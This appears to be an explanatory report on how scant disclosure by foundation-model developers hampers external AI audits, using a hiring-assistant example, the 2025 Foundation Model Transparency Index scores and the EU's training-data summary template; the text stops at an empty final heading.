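# How limited disclosure about foundation models obstructs external audits of AI systems

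## What an outside auditor needs to know about an AI system

In an external audit of an AI system, people outside the companies that make and run the system check it, or its developer's claims about it, against a stated standard. Many AI products are built on a foundation model, which is a large model that one company trains on broad data and others adapt to a wide range of tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term, and its examples included the language models BERT and GPT-3. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for roughly the same thing. The company that trains the model is its developer, and an organisation that puts the model, or a product built on it, into use is a deployer. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it trains a model and runs ChatGPT on it.

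People use the word "audit" loosely in AI. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, take a stricter sense from aerospace, which requires independent auditors to follow a traceable process under a set standard and to test at the level where a fault would arise. For a fault in the whole aircraft, they must test the whole aircraft rather than one part on a bench.

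A company's own testing fails the first condition, however good it is. The company's staff know far more about the system than any outsider, but they also have to meet a launch date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe the pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early. Internal audits are still useful for purposes such as quality control and checking legal compliance, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that outsiders do not regard them as credible.

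A benchmark score measures how a model performs on a fixed set of test questions or tasks, but it doesn't establish whether that performance is good enough for a given purpose. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures a property, from verification, which confirms that a particular claim is true; their audits involve both. An auditor can use a benchmark score as evidence, but only after learning how the company ran the test and what share of the test's questions also appeared in the model's training data (the train-test overlap). This overlap matters because a model may reproduce answers from its training data.

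### A hiring assistant, layer by layer

Suppose a small software firm sells a hiring assistant but has not trained a model of its own. It sends each application to a large developer's model through an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model running on the developer's servers. The assistant extracts the facts from a résumé, compares them with the job description, scores the applicant and produces a shortlist. A recruiter at the employer makes the final choice. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked through a design of this kind with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

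Suppose an auditor is checking whether the hiring assistant puts women at a disadvantage. One standard the auditor could use is the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines. Under this rule, a selection procedure has an adverse impact if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate, and the employer must then show that the procedure is necessary for the job. If 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women reach the shortlist, the ratio is 21/30, or 0.7, and the assistant fails. The ratio is easy to calculate, but the auditor needs facts from five layers of the system to find out why the gap arose, whether it will be there next month and which company could close it.

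The lowest layer is data. The auditor needs to know what the model learned from, particularly whether the training text included old hiring decisions whose pattern the model could have absorbed. The developer has this information, though perhaps not all of it. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) points out that organisations often reuse datasets with little insight into the choices behind them.

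An auditor also needs the model's weights, the numerical parameters set by training, and its activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing a particular input. The auditor uses these to determine whether the model represents an applicant's sex when it scores a résumé, even one without a name. The developer controls access to this evidence too, unless the model has open weights, which anyone can download and examine. Open weights do not make the training data or methods public.

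An auditor needs to know exactly which version of a model, with which settings, produced the scores under examination, and whether the employer is still getting that version. The developer can change the model behind an API without changing its name. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have substituted weaker or compressed versions under heavy load without telling evaluators, and that updates during an evaluation have invalidated earlier results. Only the company that serves the model can say for certain which version is running. An outsider can save the transcripts, times and version label, but *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists reliable proof of the version as an unsolved problem.

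The small firm holds the information about the product layer. It wrote the system prompt (the standing instructions that go to the model with every request), chose the software that reads the résumés, set the cut-off score and keeps the logs. An auditor needs all of these together, because a fault can lie in how the parts combine. Sharma and Molamohammadi give the example of a résumé reader that shows no bias when tested alone but contributes to discrimination once it feeds a particular ranking method and cut-off. For instance, it might record parental leave as missing years, which the ranking method might then penalize. If the firm later lets the assistant write to candidates and book interviews by itself, the product becomes an AI agent (a system in which a model plans and takes actions with tools), and the auditor will want a record of those actions too.

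The last layer is how the system is used. An auditor needs to know whether recruiters read past the first ten names, whether they ever overrule the ranking, who applied and who got the job. The employer knows some of this. Job platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed control applicant data that an audit may need, but according to Sharma and Molamohammadi, they have no duty to share it. Even the four-fifths rule depends on facts from this layer, since regulations don't make clear whether to compare the groups at screening, at interview or at the final offer.

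A company that builds a recruitment system on another developer's model is in the most awkward position. The EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk and makes this company responsible for meeting the requirements. (The Act calls it a "downstream provider" and reserves "deployer" for the organisation that uses the finished product.) Punzi and colleagues show how much such a company depends on the model's developer for the technical facts it needs to prove compliance. New York City's Local Law 144 instead requires the employer to obtain a bias audit every year, while the vendor can cite trade secrets and decline to take part.

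Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that even if every party cooperated, no single party would see enough to audit the whole system. They base this on a literature review and a reading of three laws, not on trial audits, but it follows fairly directly from how information is divided among the parties. An outside auditor could still assemble the information through agreements with all the companies, though this would require many agreements.

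### Three kinds of access

What an auditor can learn depends on what companies allow. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes the terms "black-box" and "white-box" from software security testing and adds "outside-the-box" for information about how a system was developed and how people use it.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. The auditor can test whether the hiring assistant scores men and women differently by submitting pairs of résumés that are identical except for the name. But there are too many possible résumés to test them all, so the auditor can find serious failures but cannot establish that there are no others. Nor can the auditor tell whether an odd result came from the model or from a filter in front of it.

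White-box access lets the auditor examine or modify the model's internals. Casper and colleagues illustrate its value with sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to pander to the user's opinions. If a simple classifier, given only the model's internal representations, cannot tell whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against political pandering than any number of answers that show no pandering. An auditor could use the same approach to test whether the hiring model registers an applicant's sex, although the tools for reading a model's internals remain imperfect, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. The auditor cannot learn from weights and activations whether the developer noticed the bias before release and released the model anyway.

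An auditor needs outside-the-box access, which covers training data, code, documentation, internal test results and deployment details. The auditor can then compare what the developer's staff found with what they changed, and can trace a fault to a dataset or a shortcut in the method. But earlier test results cannot show how an AI assistant will score a given résumé today, so someone also has to query the system.

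Most writers use "grey-box" for the range of access between black-box and white-box, in which the auditor sees some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each word of output. Sources draw the boundaries differently. For example, they disagree on how to classify fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples the auditor chooses and can bring out abilities that earlier safety training had suppressed. Casper and colleagues class it as white-box access, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes it as grey-box, and Brundage and colleagues list it as outside-the-box. Saying that an auditor "had grey-box access" therefore means little without a list of what the auditor could do.

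Giving auditors more access puts trade secrets and personal data at greater risk, and some questions need little access. For the four-fifths check, a large and realistic set of applications would probably help more than the model's weights. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) treats access as one of three resources, along with the number of queries an auditor can make and the available computing power, and examines how far one can substitute for another. Researchers have also tested the value of access directly by giving teams of auditors different levels of it.

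### Disclosure and access

Disclosure is information that a company makes public, while access is what it lets a particular auditor query, inspect or read, often in confidence.

If the developer of the hiring model publishes a description of its training data, anyone can read it without permission, including rejected applicants, trade unions, journalists and rival companies. Some of these readers are people the developer would never have chosen as auditors. They can also compare companies' disclosures, as the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index does. But developers have good reason not to publish some information, such as personal details in the training data or descriptions of safeguards precise enough to help someone defeat them. Readers also usually cannot test published claims. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, drew this lesson from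 social media, where companies had published regular transparency reports for years but rarely gave outsiders enough access to validate the figures.

Access deals with both difficulties. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement can read the raw test logs and check the published claim against them. But the rejected applicant sees only the auditor's conclusion, if the contract allows its publication, and has to trust an auditor whom the developer let in. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) observes that developers decide who gets access and in what form. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that most outside assessments still relied on public information and public products. They also found that when developers did share more, they did so through individual contracts and could influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors published.

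Brundage and colleagues conclude that publication alone can never justify trust in the most capable systems. Several of them work at organisations that assess models for developers, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have a stake in that conclusion. Their reasoning still holds, because some of the relevant facts are unsafe to publish. But companies also need to make public claims that are specific enough to be proved wrong, so that auditors have something to verify.

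### Model cards, system cards and technical reports

Developers make most of those claims in a few kinds of document. The oldest is the model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) after researchers had exposed biases in commercial face-recognition products already in use. A card was to be one or two pages long, in nine sections, including the model's intended uses and its test results for different groups of people and for combinations of those groups. The paper's two examples were a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector, both small models with a single task.

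In the original proposal, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice" and that a card should not oblige a company to reveal proprietary training techniques. They used a public dataset for the smile detector, so little information was lost. But a foundation model's training data is among the first things an auditor of the hiring assistant would ask about.

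Meta introduced system cards in February 2022 with *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues. The paper covers products such as content ranking, in which several models feed one another and human reviewers also take part, so a card for each model would not show how the whole system works. Its system card had a diagram of the components, links to the individual model cards and a worked example that readers could change. The paper points out that the cards would go out of date whenever someone retrained or replaced a component, and that the detail in them could help attackers. To reduce the risk of helping attackers, it suggests giving different readers different amounts of information, which is close to the distinction between disclosure and access.

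The meaning of "system card" has since shifted, and the term now usually refers to a developer's report on the properties, tests and safeguards of a new model or product, often with some account of outside testing. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) found in *Blueprints of Trust* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta used the term, while Google kept to model cards and Microsoft published "transparency notes", with no common format among them. Many developers also issue technical reports, which resemble research papers and focus on a model's design, training and benchmark results. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues proposed replacing these varied documents with periodic reports on a uniform list of 100 items, so that developers would no longer choose what to include.

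Brundage and colleagues compare system cards to a company's financial statements, which management prepares and an independent auditor then judges for credibility. For the hiring assistant, even a full and honest card from the model's developer would leave out much of the system, including the small firm's prompt and cut-off score and what the employer's recruiters do with the shortlist.

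## The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

An auditor of the hiring assistant would probably start with what the model's developer has published. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and several other American universities have compiled the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores each company out of 100 for what it discloses about its main model. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), covered 10 companies, which averaged 37 points. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), 14 companies took part and the average rose to 58. Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and the average fell to 40.69. The researchers announced this result in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

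Most of the 17-point fall in the index's average score comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored, though several large developers also stopped publishing facts they used to publish. The answers to individual questions are more useful to an auditor than the total scores.

### How the researchers score a company

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. Thirty-four "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour, computing power and money. Thirty "model" indicators cover the model's properties, abilities and risks, the company's tests and safeguards, and how the company releases and updates the model. Thirty-six "downstream" indicators cover who uses the model and for what, what the company forbids, and how it handles incidents. Each indicator is worth one point and comes with notes on what counts as an answer, plus an invented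 example of a good one.

The scoring can depend on small differences between developers' answers. The university's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) has put the scored reports online, including the *OpenAI Transparency Report* and the *Anthropic Transparency Report*. The first indicator covers the methods a developer uses to acquire data. OpenAI listed public internet data, data from partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers. It got no point because the scorers could not tell exactly which methods it meant. Anthropic earned the point with a similar answer that also mentioned a web crawler, paid contractors and data the company generated itself.

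In April 2025 the researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to write a report on their own model, and the researchers wrote reports on six others they considered too important to leave out. The remaining ten got no score. Zhipu AI and Stability AI never replied, while Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and others declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this kind of transparency did not suit a business that sells to other businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to other businesses.

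For the six companies that wrote no report, the researchers searched websites, model cards, papers and regulatory filings, and had an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 search the same material. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. Most of the agent's additional findings were in the downstream domain. The researchers combined the valid findings from both searches and decided every score themselves. An auditor with less time than these specialists, who worked from a checklist, will probably overlook even more of what a company has published.

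Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4 per cent and settled the other 138 by discussion. Had they marked at random, with the same share of yeses, they would have agreed on a little over half. The researchers sent every company its draft scores and gave it a week to send a first response. Long email exchanges and video calls often followed. Companies corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators on average, and the average score rose by 9.7 points from about 31. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. A fair part of the final scores therefore reflects how much work a company's staff put into the exercise.

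The index's scoring process does not test whether disclosures are true. OpenAI earned a point for publishing results of capability tests, including a score of 71 per cent on a software-engineering benchmark, but an auditor would have to check whether that score is correct.

### The scores

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scores each company on its flagship model as of May 2025, so the results may not match what the companies publish about later models.

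| Company | Model | Open weights | Who wrote the report | 2024 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Yes | Company | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | No | Company | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Yes | Company | 67–75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | No | Researchers | 51 | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | No | Company | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | No | Company | 41 | 39 |
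| OpenAI | o3 | No | Company | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Researchers | – | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Yes | Company | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Yes | Researchers | – | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | No | Researchers | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | No | Researchers | – | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | No | Researchers | – | 14 |

Two details in the table need explaining. In one passage Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 points and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 produce the average of 40.69, so the lower figures are probably left over from an earlier round of scoring. Wan and colleagues also omit AI21's 2024 score. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists AI21 among the companies that lost fewer than ten points, so its 2024 score was between 67 and 75.

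On average, companies earned 9 of the 34 upstream points, 14 of the 30 model points and 18 of the 36 downstream points. IBM earned every upstream point, while Mistral and the image-generation company Midjourney earned none. OpenAI earned one point, for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. Companies are therefore most open about usage rules and other matters that customers ask about anyway, and least open about how they made the model, which an auditor is unlikely to be able to work out from outside.

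Open weights do not guarantee a high score. The five developers that released their model's weights averaged 50 points, against 35 for the other eight, but IBM and AI21 account for the difference. The other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged only 30, though their open models are probably the best known. DeepSeek, for instance, does not disclose the mix of languages or source types in its training data. Writer, which keeps its weights private, scored 72.

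### What an auditor can find

Every indicator counts for one point, so publishing terms of use is worth as much as measuring train-test overlap, though the two are far from equal for an auditor. The counts below, from Wan and colleagues, cover some of the indicators most relevant to an audit, with two easily met ones at the top for comparison.

| What the company discloses | Companies out of 13 |
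|---|---|
| Terms of use | 13 |
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Outside parties it contracts to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| How well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Main sources of licensed data | 1 |
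| Code and prompts for repeating the tests of safeguards | 0 |
| Train-test overlap | 0 |

All the companies except Midjourney publish scores on capability tests, but none adequately discloses how much of the test material was in the model's training data. To earn the index's point for disclosing this overlap, a company has to give a figure for every benchmark result it reports and explain how it measured the overlap, for instance by looking for runs of words that occur in both the test and the training text. A company that did this for only half of its benchmarks would not get the point, so some companies may measure overlap even though none earned it. Outsiders would need the training data to measure the overlap themselves. They might be able to do this for IBM's model, because IBM describes the data in enough detail for others to reassemble it.

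An auditor could instead rerun the tests, but would need the exact prompts and code, since small differences in how someone runs a benchmark can change the result considerably. Only AI21 and IBM publish enough for others to repeat all their capability tests, and only IBM does so for its risk tests. OpenAI argued that it deserved the points for both kinds of test, because it has released two collections of testing code and many of its benchmarks are public. The scorers replied that the code did not cover everything OpenAI had reported. For example, it left out the "cyber range", a set of simulated networks in which OpenAI tests whether a model can carry out attacks. An auditor could check some of OpenAI's figures this way, but apparently not the ones about the most dangerous abilities.

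OpenAI's account of outside testing for o3 also left out important details. It named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, along with the American and British government institutes that test AI models. Stanford CRFM records that OpenAI gave almost the same answer for three indicators and earned one point, for saying who had evaluated the model's risks. Its answer on evaluation before release earned none because it did not give the terms of the work or say whether money changed hands. In its notes, Stanford CRFM also asks who controls publication of the results. Readers need these facts to judge how independent the assessors were.

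Companies are somewhat more open about versions. All 13 keep a change log, though at least six do not explain how they label and retire versions. OpenAI explains that the plain label "o3" always points to the latest release, while a dated label stays fixed, and it gives customers at least three months' notice before retiring a dated version. If the firm behind the hiring assistant had used a dated label, it could tell an auditor which version scored the applicants. However, the firm would be relying on OpenAI's word, and OpenAI does not disclose the numerical precision at which it runs the model. Lower precision is cheaper but can alter the model's answers.

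Auditors get the least information about training data. Eight of the 13 companies satisfied none of the five indicators on its size, languages, kinds of source, availability to outsiders and replicability. Satisfying all five might still not help an auditor examine the hiring assistant. The example answer for kinds of source gives percentages for social media, code, news, product listings and scientific papers, but an auditor could not learn from these whether the model was trained on old hiring decisions.

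### The fall from 58 to 41

The 2024 average covered 14 companies, five of which are missing from the 2025 edition: Adept, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI and the BigCode project. Those five averaged somewhere in the low to mid 60s in 2024. The other nine averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025. The 2025 edition also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. These four averaged 21.5, which brought the overall 2025 average down to 41.

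The companies present in both years account for about 6 of the 17 points, and changes to the list account for the other 11 or so. The 2024 list consisted entirely of volunteers, so its average left out the companies least willing to take part, while the 2025 average includes some of them. According to Stanford CRFM, 74 per cent of the companies approached in 2024 agreed to write a report, compared with 30 per cent in 2025, a drop that is itself bad for transparency.

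Even the 6-point fall is hard to interpret. Mistral lost 37 points, at least two-thirds of the nine companies' net loss. The researchers scored it on Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, in 2024 and on a closed model in 2025. Mistral and Anthropic also stopped writing their own reports. The average for the seven companies that wrote reports in both years barely fell, from 55 or 56 in 2024 to 54 in 2025.

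It matters who writes a company's transparency report, because a company that writes its own can disclose information for the first time. In 2024, when the researchers first asked for reports, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounted for much of that year's rise in scores. In 2025, the company-written reports averaged 54 points and the researchers' own averaged 25. Part of this gap must reflect differences between the companies that volunteer reports and those that don't. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as downloadable weights, where writing a report should make no difference. The companies that wrote their own reports still scored higher, with 4.6 points out of 6 against 3.5.

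The researchers also changed the questions. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 had been reworded, split or merged, often to make them stricter, and nine were unchanged. A company that published the same facts in both years could therefore have gained or lost points, and nobody has rescored the 2024 reports under the 2025 rules to measure the effect. Wan and colleagues acknowledge all these possible causes in the body of the paper, but in the abstract they say simply that progress "has deteriorated".

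Seven of the nine companies lost points, and the average held up mainly because IBM gained 31 and Writer 16. The hiring firm is more likely to have built on a model from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI, whose average score fell from about 50 to 38. Stricter questions may explain some of this decline, but IBM improved on the same questions. The six companies in all three editions gained an average of about seven points from 2023 to 2025, largely because of AI21 and Amazon, but Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places among the six to the bottom two.

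### What companies stopped disclosing

Comparing a company's disclosures on the same subject in 2024 and 2025 is more reliable than comparing total scores, and Wan and colleagues give several examples. AI21 disclosed in 2024 that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes), but it gave no figure in 2025. It also stopped disclosing figures for computing power, energy use and carbon emissions. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025.

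Meta had disclosed the type and number of chips used for its earlier model, 16,000 Nvidia A100s. For Llama 4, it disclosed the type and the total hours of use but not the number. It published no technical report for Llama 4, and it dropped the list of prohibited behaviours that it had provided for Llama 2. In the system card for GPT-4, OpenAI had described in some detail how reviewers and automated systems catch people who misuse the model. In the card for o3, it said little more on the subject than that the model can refuse to generate certain images.

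Amazon's change would matter most to the hiring firm. In 2024, Amazon said it would notify customers of new versions, warned that performance might change, and promised them time to switch. In 2025, it said it did not publicly disclose the versioning protocol for its Nova models, though its cloud service does show each model's lifecycle stage.

In most of these cases, the company had released a different model in the meantime and did not disclose the equivalent information for it. Although the company did not delete the old disclosure, an auditor of the new model still lacks that information. Wan and colleagues do not compare these examples with the number of facts that companies published for the first time, so the examples do not establish how common such losses are.

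### The reasons companies give

Companies have become more willing to acknowledge that they are withholding information. Amazon did so for 33 indicators and Google for 30. Anthropic gave the same explanation for each of 27 indicators, saying that the information is "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". It added that naming the sources of licensed data would not necessarily make development more responsible.

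Google gave more specific reasons. It says that details of its training data could help someone plant harmful material in its sources, an attack known as data poisoning. It also says that figures for computing power, combined with the number of parameters and a description of the architecture, could help competitors or attackers reconstruct its methods. It cites the lack of a standard way to measure environmental effects, and it treats the total cost of a model as confidential business information. It responds to some questions about where people use its models by saying that measurement is too complicated.

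Wan and colleagues suggest other motives. Developers facing copyright suits have reason not to list their data, and reporting a risk may make it easier for an injured customer to sue, while capability scores help sell the product. This is their interpretation, not something the companies told them, but it fits the finding that 12 companies publish capability results and four publish risk results.

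IBM's perfect upstream score shows that a company can answer all of these questions and stay in business, but it is weaker evidence that the largest developers could do the same. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and a company that spends far more on training may have more to lose by describing its methods. In general, developers disclose the least about computing power for the models that outside estimates suggest used the most.

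Security is an exception. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed enough about how they protect their model weights from theft to earn that point, though companies might be expected to keep this information private. Their willingness to disclose evidently depends on the level of detail required, and giving auditors confidential access might address some of the remaining objections to disclosure.

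### Objections to the index

One objection to the index is that a company can gain points by writing policies and filling in forms, whatever its models are like. The 9.7-point gain from the response phase lends this some support, as does IBM's report, in which nearly every answer follows the format of the researchers' examples. That makes the report easy to compare with others, but it also looks a little as if IBM wrote its answers to score well.

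The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index accepts part of the criticism. It says that earlier editions gave points for useless disclosures, such as the statement that a language model is capable of "text generation". In 2025 a company had to list the abilities that it specifically trained the model to have. For reproducibility, it had to publish working code and prompts instead of a general description. These changes help auditors because companies must now disclose things that someone can use or prove wrong. But the index kept its equal weighting, and a company can still reach a middling score while leaving out most of what an audit needs.

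Another objection is that the index is unfair to open projects. A group that releases its model, data and code has done more for auditors than one that writes a long acceptable-use policy. But releasing the weights and releasing the code earn one point each, while acceptable-use policies account for five. Developers of models that anyone can download also risk losing points on usage, because they have no good way of knowing how many people use their models or what for.

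The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index excludes non-profit and academic developers, on the grounds that their practices naturally differ from those of companies. As a result, the comparison no longer includes some of the most open projects, which might have shown what full disclosure looks like. The index also adds an indicator for data that outsiders can replicate, based on the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Open-weight developers score higher on average in all three domains.

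Critics can also point out that companies earn points for saying that they lack information. If a developer rents its computers and the cloud provider won't disclose their energy use, the developer gets the energy point for explaining what it doesn't know and why. It can earn the point on data workers' conditions by stating that it is not aware of them. The researchers introduced this approach partly in response to conversations with companies. They reasoned that a developer should not lose points for facts that another company holds, provided it names that company. This can help auditors. IBM and Writer, for example, say that they lack information from deployers about how people use their models, so an auditor knows to ask the deployers.

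The scorers do not accept every reason a company gives for withholding information. According to Stanford CRFM, Anthropic did not earn the point on payments for licensed data because it cited only its own commercial interests. It would have earned the point if it had said that its contracts forbade disclosure.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a developer the point for outside evaluation before release if it states that no outsider has evaluated the model. OpenAI named five outside evaluators but not the terms they worked under, and got zero. The rule makes sense as a measure of disclosure, because a statement that no outsider evaluated the model is a complete answer, while OpenAI's was incomplete. But a model that has had less outside scrutiny can score higher, so an auditor should read the reports rather than rely on the totals.

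The researchers have ties to the industry. The Stanford institutes behind the index have partnerships with Google and with IBM, which scored highest, and Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores. The researchers disclose these ties and say they did not affect the results. Readers can partly check this, because the published reports give the company's answer, the score and the scorers' reason for each indicator.

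The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published Wan and colleagues' paper in 2026, but no 2026 edition of the index seems to have appeared by early December. The researchers wrote the 2025 data indicators to match the EU's template for public summaries of training data, and they expected that legal requirement to raise scores from 2026.

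## Training data: the public summaries required by the EU and California

An auditor can test the hiring assistant by sending it résumés, but such tests can't reliably show what data the underlying model was trained on. A novelist who suspects that a developer trained on her book can try to make the model reproduce passages. If it does, she has good evidence, but the book may still be in the training data even if it doesn't. A job applicant who wonders whether the developer used her online profile has the same problem. Illegal images in the data are even harder to detect from outside, because the model may never output them. An auditor also needs the data to measure train-test overlap.

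Outsiders can find problems in training data when the data are public, as they did with the image dataset LAION-5B. LAION, a German non-profit, published it in 2022 as a list of more than five billion links to web images, with their captions. Developers used it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. In 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory picked out the links most likely to lead to sexual images, compared the images' digital fingerprints with databases of known child abuse material, and found matches. LAION took the dataset offline and later published a version without the links that the researchers and child-protection groups had identified.

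Outsiders could not have run this check on a private dataset without the developer's consent. Publication also created a risk, because anyone with the list could have looked for the same images, so confidential access for a qualified auditor would be safer for this kind of material. But most developers of large models now publish neither their training data nor much information about it, as the low scores on data in the 2025 transparency index show. The EU and California have passed laws that require at least a public summary.

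### What the EU requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every developer that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including developers of free and open-source models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to publish the summary by the day a new model goes on the market, and they have until 2 August 2027 to do so for models that were on the market before that date. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce this requirement with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

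Developers have to use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage of training, from the first pass over web text to later fine-tuning, and the level of detail depends on where the data came from:

- **Public datasets.** The developer names and links to each "large" one and describes the rest in general terms.
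- **Licensed and other private data.** For data licensed from rightsholders, the developer ticks a box and gives the type of content, such as text or video. It names other private datasets only if their use is already publicly known.
- **Web pages the developer collected itself.** It names its crawler (the program that collects the pages), describes how the crawler behaves, and lists the top 10 per cent of internet domains by amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.
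- **User data and synthetic data.** The developer states whether it trained on people's use of its products, and which AI models generated any artificial training data.

It must also describe how it respects website owners' opt-outs and how it removes illegal content.

These rules leave large gaps for an auditor. The size bands are very wide, and the middle one for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A public dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of its type that the developer used, so at most 33 text datasets can qualify. A set of benchmark questions would be far too small to qualify, and a collection of old hiring decisions almost certainly would be as well.

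Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset too. A developer that uses it must name it but need not list the websites in it. Developers also don't have to disclose individual works or the proportions in which they mixed their sources. The European Commission decided that such details would go beyond a "summary" and would expose trade secrets. It recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they took content from a particular website, but developers have no legal duty to answer (Scannell, 2025, *EU Releases AI Training Data Template*).

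The digital-policy group Open Future had proposed that the summaries give precise figures for the size and composition of datasets. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the group welcomed the template's categories, which followed its proposal, but objected that the Commission had reduced the level of detail.

The European Commission expected the summaries to help companies that build on a model assess how diverse its training data are and guard against discrimination. But the form has only one field for the demographic characteristics of the data as a whole, and developers have to fill it in only if they have the information readily available and consider it relevant. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether particular works are in the data. An auditor therefore has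 to treat a published summary as the developer's own claim.

### The first five summaries

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026, more than five months after the duty to publish them began. They first checked Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none. Using an index of open-source models, they then found four summaries from other developers and a Microsoft document that closely resembled the template.

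To grade the summaries, the researchers broke the template into 242 checks. Each summary gets full, half or no marks on each check, and important fields have more weight. Four groups of checks (clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness) make up a "transparency" score, and two (accessibility and comprehension) make up a "usefulness" score.

The summary for Apertus, a language model built by Swiss public universities, scored highest, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. The summaries for Hugging Face's SmolLM3, Bria AI's image generator and the Polish model Bielik each received a B+ for transparency. For usefulness, Bria's summary got an A, SmolLM3's a B+ and Bielik's a C+. Bielik's summary lost marks partly because its makers referred readers to other documents for information that belonged in the summary.

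Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model failed, with a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. It had no section on user data, and Microsoft answered the template's question about public data by stating that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft meant the document as its legal summary. Because Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, no summary is due until August 2027. The grade is fair to the document, but it isn't evidence that Microsoft broke the law.

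Bria could earn an A while revealing almost nothing about particular sources, because it trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little information. The grades don't measure legal compliance, because Blankvoort and colleagues counted the template's optional fields as mandatory. One of them scored each summary and a second then verified the scores with the first, which is a weaker check than having two people score independently. They also didn't compare the summaries with the training data.

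The biggest developers are absent regardless of these choices. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, published in December 2025, Open Future complained that major developers were releasing new models with only brief, general descriptions of their data. In January, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required. In March, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that leading developers had still published no summaries. They suspected that companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty existed but the Commission could not enforce it.

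### What developers published once fines were possible

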